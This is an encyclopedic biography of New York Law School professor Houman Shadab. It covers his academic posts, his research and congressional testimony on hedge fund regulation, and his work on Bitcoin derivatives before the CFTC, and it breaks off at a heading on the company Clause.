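# Houman Shadab: from hedge fund regulation to legal technology

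## Education, law practice and academic posts

Houman B. Shadab is an American law professor at New York Law School, an independent law school in Tribeca, Manhattan. His early scholarship was on hedge funds and derivatives, and he testified to Congress on the role of hedge funds in the financial crisis. He later turned to Bitcoin, contract software and legal technology. After years of writing about how governments should regulate financial firms, he co-founded a software startup, Clause, and began introducing law students to tools for building their own software.

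Four terms recur throughout his career. A hedge fund is a private investment pool, open mainly to wealthy people and institutions, that has fewer restrictions on strategy and fewer disclosure requirements than a mutual fund. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, a loan default or the price of Bitcoin. Legal technology is software that helps people practice law, use legal services or access the legal system. Computational law, also called law as code, is the effort to express legal rules in a form that a computer can apply. A clause that charges a borrower 5 percent on any payment more than ten days late is easy to express because it needs only a comparison of dates and a multiplication. A clause requiring the borrower to behave reasonably is much harder because someone has to judge what counts as reasonable.

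### Education, law firms and the Mercatus Center

Shadab received a bachelor's degree with high honors from the University of California at Berkeley in 1998 and a law degree from the University of Southern California in 2002. In law school he was an executive editor of the student-run law review. The dates come from a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The Society says that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that it does not edit them, so this account is probably Shadab's own.

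He then practiced law at two large corporate firms, Latham & Watkins in Los Angeles and Ropes & Gray in New York City, and joined the bars of California and New York. His biographies do not include dates for either job or details of his clients or cases. He probably worked at Latham & Watkins first, since he had studied in Los Angeles.

Before he became a full-time academic, Shadab also worked at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University in Virginia that studies markets and regulation and generally favors lighter rules. Big Think, a website of short expert talks and interviews, has a contributor page titled *Houman Shadab*. One item on the page identifies him as a senior research fellow at Mercatus. In it he expresses second thoughts about the financier Howard Sosin's plan to restructure American banks. The page's introduction calls him an associate professor at New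 York Law School, so the page seems to include titles from two successive jobs.

### Posts at New York Law School

Shadab joined New York Law School between the middle of 2009 and the autumn of 2011. The school's *2009 Commencement Program* (2009) does not list him among the full-time faculty for the 2008–09 academic year. The Federalist Society biography, which announces a talk he was to give in October 2011, places him at the school. He probably joined nearer the start of that period, because by the time of the biography he was teaching three courses, held a post in one of the school's research centers and edited a journal.

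Shadab's earliest academic rank that can be established is associate professor, the title Big Think gives him. He was a full professor by the time he spoke about Bitcoin to an advisory committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives markets. *CFTC Meeting on Clearing of Non-Deliverable Forwards and Bitcoin*, a summary by SIFMA, the main trade association of American securities firms, lists him as "Professor of Law". Trade associations are not always careful about academic ranks, but his later biographies use the same title.

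His first administrative post, which he held in 2011, was associate director of the school's Center on Financial Services Law. That year he was also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Taxation and Regulation of Financial Institutions*. He sat on the advisory boards of the *NY Business Law Journal* and the Hedge Fund Society, a British group, and was an affiliated scholar at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. He wrote a blog called Lawbitrage, a pun on arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between two markets. In October 2011 he was due to speak at the Risk USA conference in New York about how firms might use a legal version of arbitrage, rearranging their business to escape the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010.

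In May 2010 Shadab gave a keynote address on financial complexity at an investors' forum in Switzerland, where the former British prime minister Tony Blair also spoke. According to the same biography, official bodies including the Delaware Court of Chancery and the Reserve Bank of India had cited his research by then.

Shadab later became a director of the school's Center for Business and Financial Law. He held that post, and was still editor-in-chief of the journal on financial institutions, when *Prof. Houman B. Shadab* appeared on the website of *Ledger*, a scholarly journal about cryptocurrency. *Ledger* includes him on its editorial team and lists his research interests as hedge funds, derivatives, securitization (the pooling of loans into tradable securities), commercial transactions, and Bitcoin and blockchain technologies. Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that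 many computers maintain jointly.

That list mixes his old and new fields. The Bond Buyer's *Houman B. Shadab*, a contributor profile in a trade newspaper for the municipal bond market, lists him in the same post but gives only financial technology and blockchains as his research areas. Neither profile is dated, so their order is a guess from their content, but the overall change in his work is clear enough. His 2011 Federalist Society biography describes a scholar of hedge funds and credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults). By 2021, his biography gave his fields as enterprise software, legal technology and commercial transactions, and mentioned hedge funds only as a subject on which he had once testified.

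### Teaching

In 2011 Shadab taught Contracts, Corporations and a seminar on financial regulatory policy. Contracts, a standard first-year course in American law schools, covers when a promise becomes binding and how courts respond when someone breaks it. Corporations covers how companies govern themselves and what directors owe to shareholders. Only the seminar came directly from his research at the time, but contract law was later important to his work on software.

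By the autumn of 2019 he was introducing students to no-code platforms, which are tools for building software from visual elements instead of written code. That October he took a group to a workshop at Bubble, a New York company that makes one. New York Law School (2020) wrote in its alumni magazine that lawyers could now develop useful software without programming ability, other technical skills or outside investors, and that many people regard this as a "watershed development". The magazine exists partly to promote the school and does not describe anything the students built, but it does establish that Shadab was teaching the subject in person to second- and third-year students while he was still co-director of the business and finance center.

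In a February 2020 press release, New York Law School (2020) announced its first hack-a-thon, a contest in which teams or individuals build software in a short time. It was set for March 27, with Shadab as adviser. Students and alumni would use no-code software to make a legal technology application, a voice app or a chatbot. Each entry had to address an important problem in either corporate legal operations, meaning the way companies run their in-house legal work, or human rights and sustainability. The winner would receive a cash prize. That date fell in the first week of New York State's stay-at-home order for the coronavirus pandemic, so the contest is very unlikely to have taken place on campus as planned. The announcement still suggests what Shadab wanted students to attempt.

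The organizers were the school's Center for International Law and Shadab's Center for Business and Financial Law. Shadab's center housed the Business of Law Institute, which the school had founded in 2018 with the help of Steven Harber. Harber was a graduate of the school who handled legal partnerships at Seal Software, a contract software company. In February 2020 he became an unpaid senior fellow of the institute to develop its programs and find support for them. That season the school also joined the International Legal Technology Association, which gave students and staff access to its online communities and local events.

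Shadab therefore came to teach legal technology through the business side of the school. He could take it up within the finance center because the center already had an institute concerned with how legal work gets done and paid for. However, the workshop and the hack-a-thon both took place outside the regular timetable, and neither shows that he had yet created a for-credit course in legal technology.

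### The Innovation Center for Law and Technology

New York Law School already had a separate center for technology, the Innovation Center for Law and Technology. JD Journal's *NYLS Introduces the Innovation Center for Law and Technology* (2015) reported its launch in August 2015, with Professor Ari Ezra Waldman as director. The center was meant to be a place where students, lawyers, academics, entrepreneurs and users of technology could meet, learn from one another and influence the science, media and technology industries.

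The center runs teaching programs, research projects and public events. National Jurist's *NYLS unveils Innovation Center for Law and Technology* described the original plan, under which the center took over the school's Institute for Information Law and Policy and added several new units. An Intellectual Property Institute would train lawyers to protect intangible assets, in fields from entertainment to patents, and an Online Privacy Project would study the law of personal data. The new units also included an institute for community entrepreneurship, an initiative in fashion law, and Diversity 4.0, a program meant to widen access to technology and improve the representation of marginalized groups in technology and law. Existing programs in sports law and in media and entertainment law joined the center. Alumni gave $1 million to start it, including $750,000 from Arthur N. Abbey, the chairman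 of the school's board.

That plan overlapped with Shadab's work in entrepreneurship but in little else. It mainly concerned the law that governs creative and technology businesses, such as patents, privacy and publicity, whereas he was interested in software that lawyers and companies could use to do legal work. The two subjects also call for different skills. A privacy lawyer needs to know what the rules on personal data require, while someone who builds a legal chatbot has to turn rules into questions and answers that a client can follow.

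Shadab succeeded Waldman as director of the Innovation Center between 2019 and 2021. New York Law School called Waldman the director in its account of a human rights conference in June 2019, and the press release of February 2020 still identified Shadab only as co-director of the business and finance center. The earliest evidence of Shadab as director is a speaker biography for a 2021 conference at Stanford University, Stanford Law School's *Houman Shadab*. He most likely took over in the year or so after the press release.

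It is less certain that he still holds the post. Stanford Law School's undated profile, *Houman B. Shadab*, also calls him director, but its text matches the conference biography word for word. It is probably a copy of the same paragraph, so it adds no independent evidence that he has stayed in the post since the conference.

Meanwhile, the school appointed Michael Pastor, formerly New York City's chief technology lawyer, as its first dean for technology law programs. The Judge AW Center, a Maryland institute on whose board Pastor sits, announced the appointment in an undated message congratulating him. The center expected him to lead a new Data and AI Law Project and to involve more students in technology and privacy law. It also said he had held leadership roles at the Innovation Center and at the James Tricarico Jr. Institute for the Business of Law and In-House Counsel.

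The appointment put a dean in charge of the subjects that the school had taught mainly through its Innovation Center. It does not establish who directs the center. Pastor may have led it after Shadab or alongside him, and the congratulations mention neither Shadab nor a successor. The evidence supports describing Shadab only as a professor of law, and as director of the Innovation Center in 2021.

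### CodeX and Stanford

The Stanford profile is also relevant because Stanford is home to CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. Legal informatics is the study of how computers can store, find and process legal information, and it includes computational law. The university's law school and computer science department run CodeX together. Stanford Law School lists Roland Vogl, who also heads its program in law, science and technology, as executive director. The research director, Michael Genesereth, is a computer scientist with a courtesy appointment in law.

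Shadab's interests fit Stanford's CodeX center well, but there is no good evidence that he has been a fellow or affiliate or held any other position there. He spoke at a Stanford conference in 2021, but Stanford's profile and conference biography list only his New York titles. He is also missing from the list that includes Vogl and Genesereth, though it has only six people and is plainly not a full roster of CodeX. The stronger evidence is that Stanford labels Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, a "CodeX Affiliate" ahead of his Colorado post, but gives no such label to Shadab, who was also visiting from another law school.

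## Research on hedge funds and derivatives

Most of Shadab's early research concerns whether the government should regulate hedge funds more tightly. He argued against this in 2007, when markets were calm, and again before Congress in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. He also argued that the law should let ordinary people invest in the funds.

### The 2007 article in *Regulation*

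Shadab set out his position in "The Challenge of Hedge Fund Regulation", published in the spring 2007 issue of *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. Hedge funds then managed almost $1.5 trillion. He argued that their lighter regulation made them useful, especially their freedom to borrow, trade derivatives and sell short. Short sellers borrow a share and sell it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Secrecy also helps, because it lets a manager who pays for research keep the resulting idea from competitors. In Shadab's view, these freedoms let the funds profit in falling markets, take risks that other investors refuse and correct mispriced securities.

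Shadab argued for investing in hedge funds because their returns were relatively independent of share prices, which can steady a portfolio. He did not claim that they beat the market. He cited a 2005 study in which the economists Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha found that industry figures overstated returns for 1996 to 2003 by almost 4.5 percent, and that the funds did worse than the market over those years.

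Shadab conceded that hedge funds can create systemic risk, the danger that one institution's losses will spread through the financial system. The standard example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which lost $4.4 billion in 1998, partly by betting that bond yields in developing and industrialized countries would converge. The fund's leverage, the ratio of borrowed money to its own, peaked at 30 to 1. The Federal Reserve organized a rescue because it feared the effects of a default.

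Shadab treated LTCM as an exception because its losses followed a run of unlikely events, including Russia's default, and few funds still borrowed so heavily by 2007. A group led by Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had offered to buy the fund's positions. Shadab added that loans to all hedge funds and derivatives contracts with them made up only about 1 percent of American banks' credit exposure in September 1998. That average is only partly reassuring because it does not show how much of the exposure fell on a few large lenders.

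He preferred the example of Amaranth Advisors, which lost $6.6 billion on natural gas trades within a few weeks in September 2006. Buyers quickly took over its assets, and its trading partners recovered all their collateral. Shadab described the loss as about one-third more than LTCM's, though by his own figures it was 50 percent more. Representative Stephen Lynch challenged the comparison at the 2008 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Hedge Funds and the Financial Market*, 2009). Lynch said that Amaranth had mostly bet on one commodity and could sell its better assets in a healthy market. LTCM had used less than $3 billion of its own money to build positions of about $100 billion, along with derivatives whose face value exceeded $1 trillion. Lynch's argument was stronger, because the danger a fund poses to outsiders depends on what it owes and to whom, and neither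 can be reliably judged from the size of its loss.

Shadab objected to new rules mainly over mandatory disclosure. Disclosure helps a fund when it attracts investors or cheaper credit, and hurts the fund when competitors copy its trades. The best balance differs from fund to fund, so a single rule would force some to reveal too much. He also relied on Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who in 2006 rejected a government database of hedge fund positions. Regulators would have to collect sensitive data from every major firm in the market, process it at least daily, and act on a warning without setting off a rush to sell.

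Shadab thought that hedge funds were becoming more open without being forced to. After a court overturned a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required most hedge fund advisers to register, 90 percent of the funds that had registered under the rule stayed registered. This supports his point about voluntary disclosure, but it also suggests that registration was little burden to the funds.

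The crisis also damaged Shadab's argument that banks, as lenders and trading partners, would keep hedge funds in check. He had expected the growing role of investment banks to improve risk monitoring, but within 18 months several of those banks had failed or needed rescue because they had misjudged their own risks.

### Opening hedge funds to ordinary investors

In *Hedging One's Bets* (2008), a Mercatus policy brief, Shadab explained that federal law keeps people of modest means out of hedge funds only indirectly, through the conditions that funds must meet to avoid other rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who sells securities to the public must register them and publish detailed information. A fund can avoid this by selling privately, without advertising, to people the law presumes can look after themselves. An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, or with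 an income of $200,000 in each of the last two years ($300,000 for a married couple). About 8.5 percent of American households met one of these tests.

Two more statutes narrow the group. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 exempts funds with fewer than 500 investors from filing regular public reports. The Investment Company Act of 1940 restricts mutual funds' strategies, and *Suggestions for Regulation of Hedge Funds Following the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2008), by former SEC chairman David Ruder, describes how a hedge fund can avoid those restrictions. It can keep to fewer than 100 owners, which gives its manager little reason to accept small savers, or it can sell only to "qualified purchasers", who have at least $5 million in investments.

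In *An Artifact of Law*, Shadab argued that the wealth tests for hedge fund investors result from the exemptions the funds use, and that nothing in the funds' economics requires such tests. Ordinary investors could already buy funds tied to commodity prices or make complicated trades through a cheap online account, so the law let them take similar risks while denying them a tool that might reduce the risk of a whole portfolio. He proposed either relaxing the limits on mutual funds or letting the public buy into unregistered funds, probably through a pool that invests in several of them. He also wanted to end the ban on advertising. Australia, Ireland, Hong Kong and others already let ordinary investors into hedge funds.

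Shadab's comparison of hedge funds with other risky products is persuasive, but his account of who would invest in them is weaker. He expected unsophisticated people to stay away because they tend to invest in companies they know. However, he also wanted to let hedge funds advertise, and advertising is partly meant to make unfamiliar products familiar. Hedge funds also commonly lock up investors' money for three months to two years, which matters more to a household with few savings than to a pension fund.

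At the 2008 hearing, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, gave a different reason for the wealth tests. He agreed that wealth does not make a person sophisticated, but said he had always thought the threshold was about the ability to withstand losses. Evidence that many people of modest means understand hedge funds does not show that they can withstand losses.

The wealth tests were still in place in September 2025, when *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (Alquist and Lewis 2025) described the pool of investors as largely restricted to people and institutions that meet them. Congress tightened the tests in 2010, when it stopped counting the value of a person's home toward the $1 million. It loosened the rules in 2012 by telling the SEC to allow advertising for private offerings sold only to qualified investors, and in 2020 the SEC let holders of certain professional licenses qualify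 regardless of wealth. The 2020 change matches part of Shadab's argument because it tests knowledge directly, but it leaves in place the separate $5 million requirement for funds that sell only to qualified purchasers.

### The 2008 testimony

The House Oversight Committee held its hearing on hedge funds on November 13, 2008. Shadab appeared on a panel with Ruder, Lo and Joseph Bankman, a tax scholar at Stanford. Five fund managers followed, including George Soros and Kenneth Griffin. The committee's chairman said the five had earned an average of more than $1 billion the previous year.

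In his written testimony, *Hedge Funds and the Financial Market* (2008), Shadab said that hedge funds had not caused the financial crisis and were helping to limit it. He also said that their short selling had exposed badly run financial companies without causing them to collapse. He called for the government to strictly enforce existing law against the funds, but warned that changing how it regulated them could harm investors and make the economy less stable.

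To support the first finding, he pointed out that hedge funds did not make mortgage loans, package them into securities or rate the securities. By September 2008, financial institutions had written down $760 billion on such products. Banks accounted for $580 billion of this, while hedge funds and all other nonbank institutions together accounted for $60 billion. Funds that specialized in buying other companies' troubled securities held about $108 billion, which he thought helped stop prices from falling further.

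It was harder to determine how far hedge funds had fed the boom by buying collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a security backed by a pool of other debts, often mortgage bonds. Its creators divide it into slices, and the riskiest slice takes the first losses so that the others can earn high credit ratings. Shadab estimated that funds specializing in CDOs had about $7 billion in July 2007. With borrowing at the top of the usual range, ten times their own money, they could have bought $70 billion of CDOs, or less than 8 percent of a $900 billion market. A broader group of funds that traded such securities had $26.27 billion and, by the same calculation, could have bought at most 29 percent of the market.

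The committee's majority staff had a much higher estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which put hedge funds' share at 46 percent of all CDOs and more than 70 percent of the riskiest slices. Shadab relied on International Monetary Fund figures that put their share of the riskiest slices at only about 10 percent.

His ceiling depends heavily on which funds he counted. Hedge funds in structured credit, the wider business of repackaged loans, held almost $70 billion, and he reached the $7 billion by assuming that CDO specialists made up a tenth of them. If all of those funds had borrowed tenfold to buy CDOs, their share would have been 77 percent. That is surely too high, but it shows how little could be determined from the available data.

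When asked whether hedge funds had helped the subprime mortgage market grow, Shadab said they had not. He argued that the riskiest slice was usually 5 percent or less of a CDO, and that CDOs existed to create highly rated securities for buyers such as pension funds. Lo thought that hedge funds had certainly helped the market grow by taking slices that few others wanted. Lo's answer fits the structure of a CDO better, because the other slices can look safe only if someone bears the first losses. Shadab replied that banks could have found other buyers or kept the slices themselves, as they often did.

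Shadab's best example of a short seller was David Einhorn, a fund manager who bet against Lehman Brothers and publicly questioned its accounts months before it failed. Shadab also noted that an investment fund tracking financial shares fell almost 39 percent from September 19 to October 8, 2008, while the SEC banned short sales of those shares. This shows that prices could collapse without new short selling, though nobody knows how they would have moved without the ban.

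In January 2009 Shadab extended the argument in a second Mercatus brief, *Hedge Funds and the Financial Crisis*, which compared hedge funds with more heavily regulated institutions. The average hedge fund lost a record 18.3 percent in 2008, but the industry still did much better than mutual funds. Hedge funds' average leverage was 3.9 to 1, compared with roughly 12–17 to 1 for banks and 20–33 to 1 for the large investment banks. Shadab concluded that wide-ranging regulation is not always necessary to protect investors or keep markets stable.

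The figures support the narrower claim that hedge funds cushioned losses, but not Shadab's 2008 statement that the funds almost always made money whatever the market did. Average leverage also hides the funds most likely to cause trouble. Shadab mentioned in his own testimony that some funds borrowed 10 to 20 times their capital.

Shadab told Congress that hedge funds had not needed any taxpayer money. That was true of direct aid at the time, but the funds borrowed from and traded with banks that taxpayers had rescued. The following year, Williams of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, testified that a program meant to revive lending let hedge funds borrow from the Federal Reserve for the first time.

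### The dispute over disclosure

Ruder and Lo agreed with Shadab that hedge funds had not been the main cause of the crisis, and neither wanted to stop the funds from taking risks, but they disagreed with him about what regulators should know.

Ruder wanted Congress to let the SEC register and inspect all hedge fund advisers, examine how they managed risk, and collect the sizes of their positions and the names of their trading partners. The SEC would share this information confidentially with the Federal Reserve. He had urged Congress to create a similar system in 1998, after the hedge fund LTCM nearly collapsed. He worried that when nobody knows who is exposed to a failing firm, everyone may assume the worst and stop trading.

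Lo (2008), in *Hedge Funds, Systemic Risk, and the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008*, proposed that funds with more than $1 billion in gross notional exposure (the combined face value of their positions) confidentially report their assets, leverage, holdings, lenders and investors. He also proposed a "Capital Markets Safety Board", modeled on the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, to study every financial failure and publish its findings. Lo told the committee that he worked with a firm that managed hedge funds, so he had no obvious interest in burdening them.

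Shadab repeated Bernanke's objections and added that official monitoring can make investors careless. He said the SEC had run a program to supervise the large investment banks, and the market wrongly trusted it to control their risks. Lo's plan addressed some of the practical difficulties. Regulators could get the data from prime brokers, the few large firms that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. The brokers could replace each fund's name with a code or send only calculated risk measures. This would protect trading secrets and reduce the work, but it would not solve the problem of how to respond to a warning without causing the panic regulators feared.

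Shadab and Lo's practical dispute reflected a disagreement about how to respond to missing evidence. In 2007 Shadab had argued that there was little basis for further regulation without a good measure of systemic risk. Lo thought the lack of a measure was the reason to collect data. He had found indirect warning signs from 2004 onward, including closer correlations between different types of hedge fund, but he told the committee that nobody could reach firm conclusions without better information. Lo's position on reporting is stronger, because regulators cannot learn whether the risk is small without data. His argument does not justify limits on what funds may do, and he did not ask for any.

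Much of the industry was also more open to disclosure than Shadab was. The law firm Davis Polk told clients in its *Investment Management Regulatory Update* (2008) that most of the managers at the hearing supported giving regulators more information in confidence.

### Regulation after 2010

Congress largely followed Ruder in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Until then, an adviser with fewer than 15 clients could avoid SEC registration. The SEC had tried to close this gap in 2004 by counting each investor in a fund as a client, but in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006) a federal appeals court held that the client was the fund itself. An adviser could therefore manage billions of dollars for hundreds of people and still have only a handful of clients. Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption, so most advisers with at least $150 million in private funds now have to register and file confidential reports with regulators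 on Form PF.

Shadab had warned that new rules might reduce the funds' performance and weaken American competitiveness. The industry grew anyway, and by early 2024 hedge funds managed more than $5.2 trillion in net assets, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Role of Hedge Funds in Financial Markets* (2025). This growth makes it unlikely that the rules did serious damage, though it doesn't prove that they did no harm.

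Recent research supports Shadab on some points. Alquist and Lewis reviewed past cases of hedge fund distress and concluded that only LTCM threatened the wider financial system. They also credited the reforms since the crisis, including greater transparency, with making the system safer, a view closer to Ruder's than to Shadab's. Both 2025 reviews have ties to the industry. Alquist works for the Managed Funds Association, the hedge funds' trade body, and Lewis consulted for it. The association also supported the other review, and Griffin, one of the managers at the 2008 hearing, sits on the committee behind it.

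Even so, Alquist and Lewis's review includes evidence that complicates Shadab's claim that hedge funds steady markets. One study found that hedge funds usually make share prices more accurate, but that the shares they own most heavily become less accurately priced in a liquidity crisis, when cash and buyers are scarce. Another found that after Lehman failed, shares held by its hedge fund clients became harder to trade than similar shares.

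The review explains this with a model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen. When prices fall, lenders demand more collateral and funds have to sell. If there are few buyers, those sales push prices down further, and lenders demand even more collateral. Officials worried about a similar spiral in March 2020, when hedge funds sold large amounts of US Treasury bonds and the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale to keep the market working. How much of that turmoil the funds caused is still disputed.

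### Credit default swaps and fund governance

While at New York Law School, Shadab wrote law review articles on credit default swaps and hedge fund governance and testified on executive pay. He had already taken a position on swaps and governance in 2008.

A credit default swap is a contract that works much like insurance on a debt. A bank that has lent $10 million might pay another firm $100,000 a year for protection. If the borrower defaults and the bank recovers only half the loan, the other firm pays the missing $5 million. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer does not need to own the debt, so people can also use swaps to bet on a default.

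Hedge funds accounted for about 58 percent of trading in these contracts by 2006. Shadab admitted that the protection had probably encouraged banks to create and buy more CDOs, since many would not have done so without a way to hedge. He compared the swaps to seat belts that may have led CDO "drivers" to go faster but reduced the injuries in the crash, and he blamed the drivers. He cited the orderly settlement of swaps on Lehman's debt as evidence that hedge funds had managed the risk.

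The analogy works only if the seller of protection can pay. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection that the government rescued it in September 2008. Ruder testified that doubts about whether sellers could meet their obligations had worsened the crisis, and he wanted Congress to repeal the law that kept most swaps outside regulation. At the hearing, Shadab said that the problems lay with insurers and that moving all derivatives onto a central exchange would go too far. He accepted that the market lacked central information about who owed what, but regarded this as a problem with the contracts, regardless of who traded them.

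Shadab's view of hedge fund governance rested mainly on how managers are paid. They typically receive 20 percent of profits, and most funds have a high-water mark, so managers must recover past losses before earning that fee again. Many also invest their own money. Shadab cited a study of 7,535 funds that linked larger personal stakes to better returns, and other research suggesting that managers take fewer risks when their fund is in danger of collapse.

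Ruder thought that the same pay arrangements encouraged managers to take large risks. A manager shares in the gains but does not have to refund earlier fees after a loss, so a large bet can pay off better for the manager than for investors. The manager's own investment in the fund reduces this problem only if it is large compared with the possible fee.

Investors can restrain a manager only if they know what the fund is doing. Shadab told the committee that it was unheard of for hedge funds not to make substantial disclosures to their investors. Representative John Tierney replied that some of the funds on the next panel had disclosed very little. Lo said that disclosure varied, that funds generally had no obligation to be transparent, and that many managers set up hedge funds partly to keep their methods private.

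## Bitcoin derivatives and the contract software company Clause

Shadab moved from finance to software through his work on Bitcoin. On October 9, 2014, he spoke to an advisory committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). His biographies call this testimony, but Global Finance's *CFTC Considers Regulating Bitcoin Derivatives* described the event as a public discussion, not a hearing. In his written statement, *Regulating Bitcoin and Block Chain Derivatives*, Shadab (2014) argued that Bitcoin is a commodity under existing law and asked the agency to consider an exemption for some derivatives that run on a blockchain.

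Shadab already knew one of the other speakers well, Jerry Brito, who ran Coin Center, a new nonprofit that works on digital currency policy. Shadab, Brito and Andrea Castillo wrote *Bitcoin Financial Regulation* (2015), a law review article predicting that the next major wave of Bitcoin rules would target financial instruments. They pointed out that these new instruments relied much less than older ones on banks and other intermediaries, which regulators find easy to supervise.

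### What a Bitcoin derivative is for

In 2014 the price of Bitcoin moved about 3 percent on an average day. A shop that accepted bitcoins but paid its suppliers in dollars could lose its profit on a sale before converting the bitcoins to dollars. A derivative lets the shop fix a price in advance, as farmers and oil companies have long done. CoinDesk (2014), a news site that covers digital currencies, reported that many institutions were hesitant to enter the Bitcoin market until such tools existed.

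Leonard Nuara, president of the trading platform TeraExchange, gave the committee an example, recorded in the CFTC's transcript *Global Markets Advisory Committee Meeting* (2014). Bitcoin trades at $375, and two parties agree on a price of $350 for a later date. On that date, one pays the other the difference between $350 and an index of Bitcoin prices, in dollars and without exchanging any bitcoins.

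Under the contract, a shop that sells 100 bitcoins ends up with $35,000 whether the index rises or falls. If the index falls to $320, the shop sells its bitcoins for $32,000 and receives $3,000 from the other party. If the index rises to $400, the shop sells them for $40,000 and pays the other party $5,000. Nuara described his customer as someone who needed to buy bitcoins, but the payments he gave suit a seller, since a buyer would receive money when the price rose and pay when it fell.

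The same contract also lets people bet on Bitcoin's price. TeraExchange accepted only institutions, but Shadab noted in his statement that most firms then offering Bitcoin derivatives served retail traders, who probably had less need to hedge than merchants.

### What Shadab asked the CFTC to do

Shadab told the committee that Bitcoin was best understood as a digital commodity. The Commodity Exchange Act, the main law on American derivatives, separates "excluded" commodities, such as currencies, from "exempt" ones, such as gold and silver. He considered Bitcoin an exempt commodity because people could use its network to send many kinds of messages besides payments. Calling it only a currency, he said, would be like thinking of the internet as only a network for email.

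Commissioner Mark Wetjen interrupted to ask why Bitcoin's category mattered. Shadab answered that treating Bitcoin as a currency could bring in banking regulators and monetary authorities with different concerns. It would also draw attention to the special rules for currency contracts, but he thought the important question was whether the seller had to deliver actual bitcoins. He conceded that the category might make little difference to the final rules.

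Delivery mattered because the agency has much less power over forwards than over futures. A forward is typically a private agreement to deliver something later, while a future is a standardized contract that traders can easily pass on or cancel out. Shadab listed several features that suggest a contract is a future, including standard terms, interchangeable contracts, cash settlement and a central body between buyer and seller.

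Some Bitcoin platforms had features of both. ICBIT called itself a futures exchange and sold standardized contracts lasting one to three months. But according to Shadab, its customers delivered real bitcoins, and ICBIT was not the counterparty to their trades. He thought a digital item could count as physically delivered, since the agency already accepted this for pollution rights.

His written statement also said that Bitcoin swaps traded too rarely for the agency to require central clearing, in which a clearinghouse takes over both sides of each contract and pays if one party defaults. The clearinghouse needs reliable prices to know how much collateral to demand, and enough traders to take over a defaulter's positions. TeraExchange's contract had first traded only the day before the meeting, so Shadab was surely right.

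In part of his testimony, Shadab described derivatives that would run on a blockchain. Software would hold both parties' collateral, collect a price from an outside data source, called an oracle, and pay whoever was owed money. Some steps would require digital signatures from several people. Shadab expected such contracts to trade and settle faster and more cheaply because they needed fewer intermediaries. He imagined a farmer whose software would automatically enter a futures contract when the projected price of a crop fell too low.

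He then suggested that developers could build the 23 core principles for American futures exchanges into the code itself. If the code achieved the agency's aims, the agency might exempt the contract from some of its rules. Global Finance reported that he wanted a "hands-off approach" but omitted this condition. As in his work on hedge funds, he was willing to accept private arrangements in place of some regulation. He told the committee that developers should try their ideas and see how well they could protect consumers, investors and markets.

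Code can enforce a limit on the size of a position or send a regulator a record of every trade, but it is much less suited to enforcing the principle that a contract should not be easy to manipulate. CFTC staff had questioned TeraExchange's first choice of index because it used very few prices. The company built another that drew on several Bitcoin exchanges, gave more weight to those with more trading and reduced the effect of extreme prices. Even with the new index, when the company's software flagged odd activity on one exchange, employees had to telephone the exchange to ask about the traders, then decide whether to believe its answer that nobody was moving the market.

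Wetjen closed the meeting by saying that the uses Shadab had described could be so compelling that ignoring them would be "a real mistake".

### American regulation since 2014

The CFTC adopted the first part of Shadab's argument within a year. In September 2015, it ruled that Bitcoin and other virtual currencies were commodities in a case against Coinflip, a company that had offered Bitcoin options without registering. Shadab told CoinDesk (2015) that the agency's oversight of the technology remained limited. WatersTechnology's *With Order, CFTC Officially Deems Bitcoin a Regulated Commodity* quoted the agency's enforcement director as saying that innovation did not excuse anyone from the rules that applied to everyone else.

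The agency also acted against TeraExchange. The law firm Skadden (2016) explained that the platform had presented certain prearranged trades as evidence of a real market. These appear to have been the first trades that Nuara announced at the 2014 meeting. The case weakens the argument for relying on a platform's own controls, because TeraExchange had spent months convincing the agency's staff that it could detect manipulation.

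Bitcoin derivatives nevertheless entered the mainstream in December 2017, when two large Chicago exchanges listed Bitcoin futures. They used the same procedure as TeraExchange, in which an exchange certifies that its own contract follows the law. The CFTC was stricter with platforms that tried to operate outside the regulatory system. In 2023 a CFTC official announced settlements with three decentralized finance platforms, which use blockchain software in place of conventional intermediaries, for offering unregulated derivatives.

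In May 2026 the agency approved a Bitcoin contract with no expiry date as a future, after years of treating such contracts as swaps. According to the law firm Cahill's *True Perpetuals Come Onshore* (2026), the decision relied partly on the contract's standard terms and interchangeability, two of the signs Shadab had listed. It also relied on the depth of the Bitcoin market, which had been thin when he spoke. Cahill warned that a court might still reject the classification, because the law refers to a contract for future delivery and this one never expires.

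The blockchain exchange that Shadab had imagined arrived six months later. On November 16, 2026, the CFTC announced its first approvals for a firm that would execute and settle derivatives on blockchain-based systems, according to Halvorsen's *CFTC clears blockchain derivatives exchanges in blitz* (2026). EconoTimes' *CFTC Approves Backpack Affiliates for U.S. Crypto Trading and Clearing* (2026) described two separate orders, which registered one affiliate of the crypto company Backpack as an exchange and another as a clearinghouse. The firm did not receive an exemption. The agency's chairman said that week that platforms serving ordinary Americans must register as exchanges or work through a licensed one, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners* (2026).

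Shadab was therefore right that blockchains could support regulated derivatives, but the CFTC has not treated code as a substitute for registration. In its *Recommendations for the CFTC*, a16z crypto asked the agency not to require registration for apps that enable certain decentralized transactions and meet set conditions. The firm invests in crypto companies and would benefit from such a rule.

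### Clause and Shadab's role

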